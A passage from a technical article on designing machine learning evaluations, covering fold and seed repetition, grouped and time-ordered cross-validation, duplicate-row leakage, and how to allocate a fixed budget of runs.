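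In Burns and colleagues' study, a significant difference applies only to the molecules in the test set. The same test under repeated cross-validation comes closer to supporting a general claim, but the cross-validation scores can't be compared with published scores from the official split. A researcher with a small official test set can use both the official split and repeated cross-validation.

Ash and colleagues consider this kind of analysis less critical for the much larger datasets of computer vision and language processing.

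### Folds and seeds together

Training with several seeds on every fold separates variation caused by the data from variation caused by training, and can reveal that a method sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the data. But it is a less efficient way to make the average more precise.

Suppose scores vary between folds with a standard deviation of 1.0 point and between seeds on the same fold with one of 0.5 points. If the folds were independent, five folds with one seed each would give a standard error of

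$$\sqrt{\frac{1.0^2}{5}+\frac{0.5^2}{5}}=0.50$$

With three seeds per fold, the second term becomes $0.5^2/15$ and the standard error is 0.47, only 7% lower for three times as many runs. A second round of five-fold cross-validation with new folds would usually be a better use of the extra computation.

Benchmarks can also choose seeds or folds separately for each dataset. WILDS uses folds only for its poverty dataset, which covers a limited number of countries, so the score depends heavily on which countries are in the test set.

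### Several records from one patient

A random split assumes that any record could equally well have been in the training set or the test set. Purucker and colleagues explain with an example that whether this holds depends on how the model will be used as well as on the data. An analyst looking for fraud among past transactions can split them at random, because the unchecked transactions come from the same period as the checked ones. An analyst who wants to stop fraud as it happens has to test on transactions later than the training ones, since a random split would let the model learn from the future.

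Medical data often have several records per patient. Grouped cross-validation handles this by assigning whole patients to folds:

1. List the patients, or whatever the groups are.
2. Divide them among the folds so that the folds have similar numbers of records and similar shares of each class.
3. Put all of a patient's records in that patient's fold, and then cross-validate as usual.

*A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) compared random splits with splits that kept each person's cells together. The task was to recognise leukaemia cells in a public set of 10,661 images of single blood cells from 73 people. A random split puts cells from the same person in both the training and test sets, so a model can do well by learning how that person's sample was stained. Random splitting raised the ROC-AUC by about 0.04.

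The figure comes from classifiers trained on fixed features from a pretrained network. A network that adjusts all its weights can memorise more about each person, so the effect might be larger, but Albzour did not test that. Other studies of this dataset have reported F1 scores above 97%, while entries in the original competition, which tested on new patients, scored in the high eighties to low nineties.

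Albzour's main experiment combined training on three folds of patients and three seeds with a single test on 1,867 images from 28 other people. The best network reached a ROC-AUC of 0.882, with a standard deviation of 0.016 across seeds.

That standard deviation does not include the variation from the choice of 28 people, and the number of images is a poor guide to the size of that variation. With about 67 images per person and a correlation of 0.3 between errors on the same person's images, the test set provides only about as much information as 90 independent images. For this reason, Albzour resampled whole patients, not images, to calculate confidence intervals.

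Ignoring groups can also change which method wins. Purucker and colleagues replaced grouped test splits with random ones on two datasets and compared the model rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The values were 0.49 and 0.60, so about a quarter of model pairs swapped order on one dataset and a fifth on the other. Two datasets are not enough to say how common this is.

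In the full benchmark, tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that predict from a new table without further training, did best on small datasets with random splits. Grouped splits were still associated with worse ranks for these models after the researchers accounted for dataset size and other properties.

Grouped evaluation is less standardised than random splitting. When each record has its own label, BeyondArena removes the column that identifies the group, so that models don't learn to rely on it. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on a newer foundation model, describes a slightly different procedure that includes this column in the model's input. Keeping the column instead of dropping it substantially changed the ranking of models in BeyondArena (tau 0.43).

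### Predicting the future

When a model will work on future data, the test records have to be later than the training records. Researchers can still get several scores by moving the cut-off date back. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of records for each year from 2018 to 2025 and retrains its model every year:

| Training years | Test year |
|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | 2022 |
| 2018–2022 | 2023 |
| 2018–2023 | 2024 |
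| 2018–2024 | 2025 |

BeyondArena uses this scheme and sets the length of the test period according to the application. It excludes any split that would train on less than half of the data, such as an earlier cut-off that leaves only three of the eight years for training.

The four scores are not repetitions of the same experiment, because the earlier models train on less data and conditions may have changed between the test years. Their average is still more informative than the score for 2025 alone, since 2025 could be an unusual year, but a researcher should also report each year's score.

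The tuning data need the same treatment. Tuning on a random part of the training years can favour settings that work only when the model has been trained on data from the same period. In BeyondArena, tuning on grouped or time-ordered validation data gave better average results than tuning on random folds, although the ranking of the models stayed the same.

### Duplicates that grouped folds miss

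Keeping each person in one fold does not remove every leak. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) reports one in a dataset of students' answers on a tutoring website, which researchers use to predict whether a student will get the next question right.

Some questions involve more than one skill, and an older version of the file has a separate row for each skill. A single answer to a question on fractions and decimals therefore appears in two consecutive rows with the same label. Of the 459,208 rows with a skill label, 176,103 are such copies.

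One of the model's inputs was the share of the student's last ten answers that were correct. For copied rows, those ten included the answer the model was supposed to predict. This input alone separated right from wrong answers with a ROC-AUC of 0.965 on the copied rows, compared with 0.674 on the first copy of each answer.

Grouped folds could not have prevented this, because both rows belong to the same student and end up in the same fold. More folds or more seeds would only have given a more precise estimate of the inflated score. Padi and colleagues caught the error by checking how well each input predicted the answer on its own, a test that takes little computation and works on any dataset. After they removed the copies and rebuilt the dataset, the models' scores fell. They then ran each experiment 15 times over different folds and seeds, with no student in more than one part of the split.

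Before splitting, the researcher also needs to check for near-duplicates in different groups, such as two photographs of the same scene from different websites. The researcher can then delete the extra copies or treat all copies as one group.

### When a designed fixed split is better

Grouped folds need enough groups of similar size. Ash and colleagues note that chemists can cross-validate by chemical family if the molecules divide into non-overlapping groups of roughly equal size. If one family contains 60% of the molecules, five equal folds are impossible. A dataset from three hospitals allows at most three folds when grouped by hospital, and the average score across them would be a poor estimate of performance at hospitals in general.

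In such cases, a fixed split designed for the purpose can be more informative. It can set aside one hospital or the most recent year, so that everyone studies the same change in conditions. The WILDS camera-trap split works this way. The result applies only to that change, so a method that does well at one new hospital may fail at another.

When a fixed split tests a model on data from one new hospital, it makes sense to repeat runs with different seeds, especially because scores under changed conditions can vary a lot between runs, as they did on the tissue images in WILDS. The spread across seeds still doesn't include the uncertainty from testing on only one new hospital.

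### How to spend ten runs

The 1,000 photographs from the earlier examples show how much the design matters. The table assumes that tuning is finished, accuracy is 95%, and two models' errors on the same photograph have a correlation of 0.5.

| Ten runs on 1,000 photographs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten seeds on one split, 200 test photographs | 1.14 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation, once | 0.69 |
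| Ten random splits, 200 test photographs each | 0.67 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, twice | 0.60 |

With an official test set of 10,000 photographs, ten seeds on the fixed split would give 0.16 points, so a large test set helps more than any way of reusing a small dataset. The next table gives a suitable design for common situations. The size limits are rough, and researchers need more data if they expect differences of a few tenths of a point rather than several points.

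| Labelled data | Time per run | Claim | Design | Ten final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under about 10,000 independent examples | Minutes | One method beats another | Repeated k-fold, tuning inside each training part | Five folds, twice, with a new seed for each run |
| Under about 10,000 independent examples | Hours or days | One method beats another | Five-fold, once, tuning on one validation split inside each training part | Five folds for the new method, the same five for the older one |
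| Official test set of a few hundred examples | Any | One method beats another | Official split for comparison with earlier papers, folds for the conclusion | Five seeds on the official split, five folds on all the data |
| Official test set of 10,000 or more, large training set | Hours or days | A gain of a point or more | Fixed split, paired test over items and seeds | Five seeds for each method |
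| Official test set of 10,000 or more, large training set | Hours or days | A gain of 0.1 to 0.3 points | New splits of all the data, or a larger fresh test set | Five new splits, the same for both methods |
| Several records per patient, text or site | Any | The method works for new patients, texts or sites | Grouped folds | Five grouped folds, twice, with new groupings |
| Dated records | Any | The method works on future data | Several cut-off dates | Five dates with two seeds each |
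| One or two distinct new sources | Any | The method copes with this particular change | Designed fixed split | Ten seeds |
| Thousands of untouched examples from the intended use | Any | This trained model has this accuracy | One test at the end, with an interval over items | One final run, the other nine for tuning |
| Test questions only | Too long to repeat | This trained model beats that one | Paired test over questions | Ten runs of a much smaller model, to estimate the effect of the seed |
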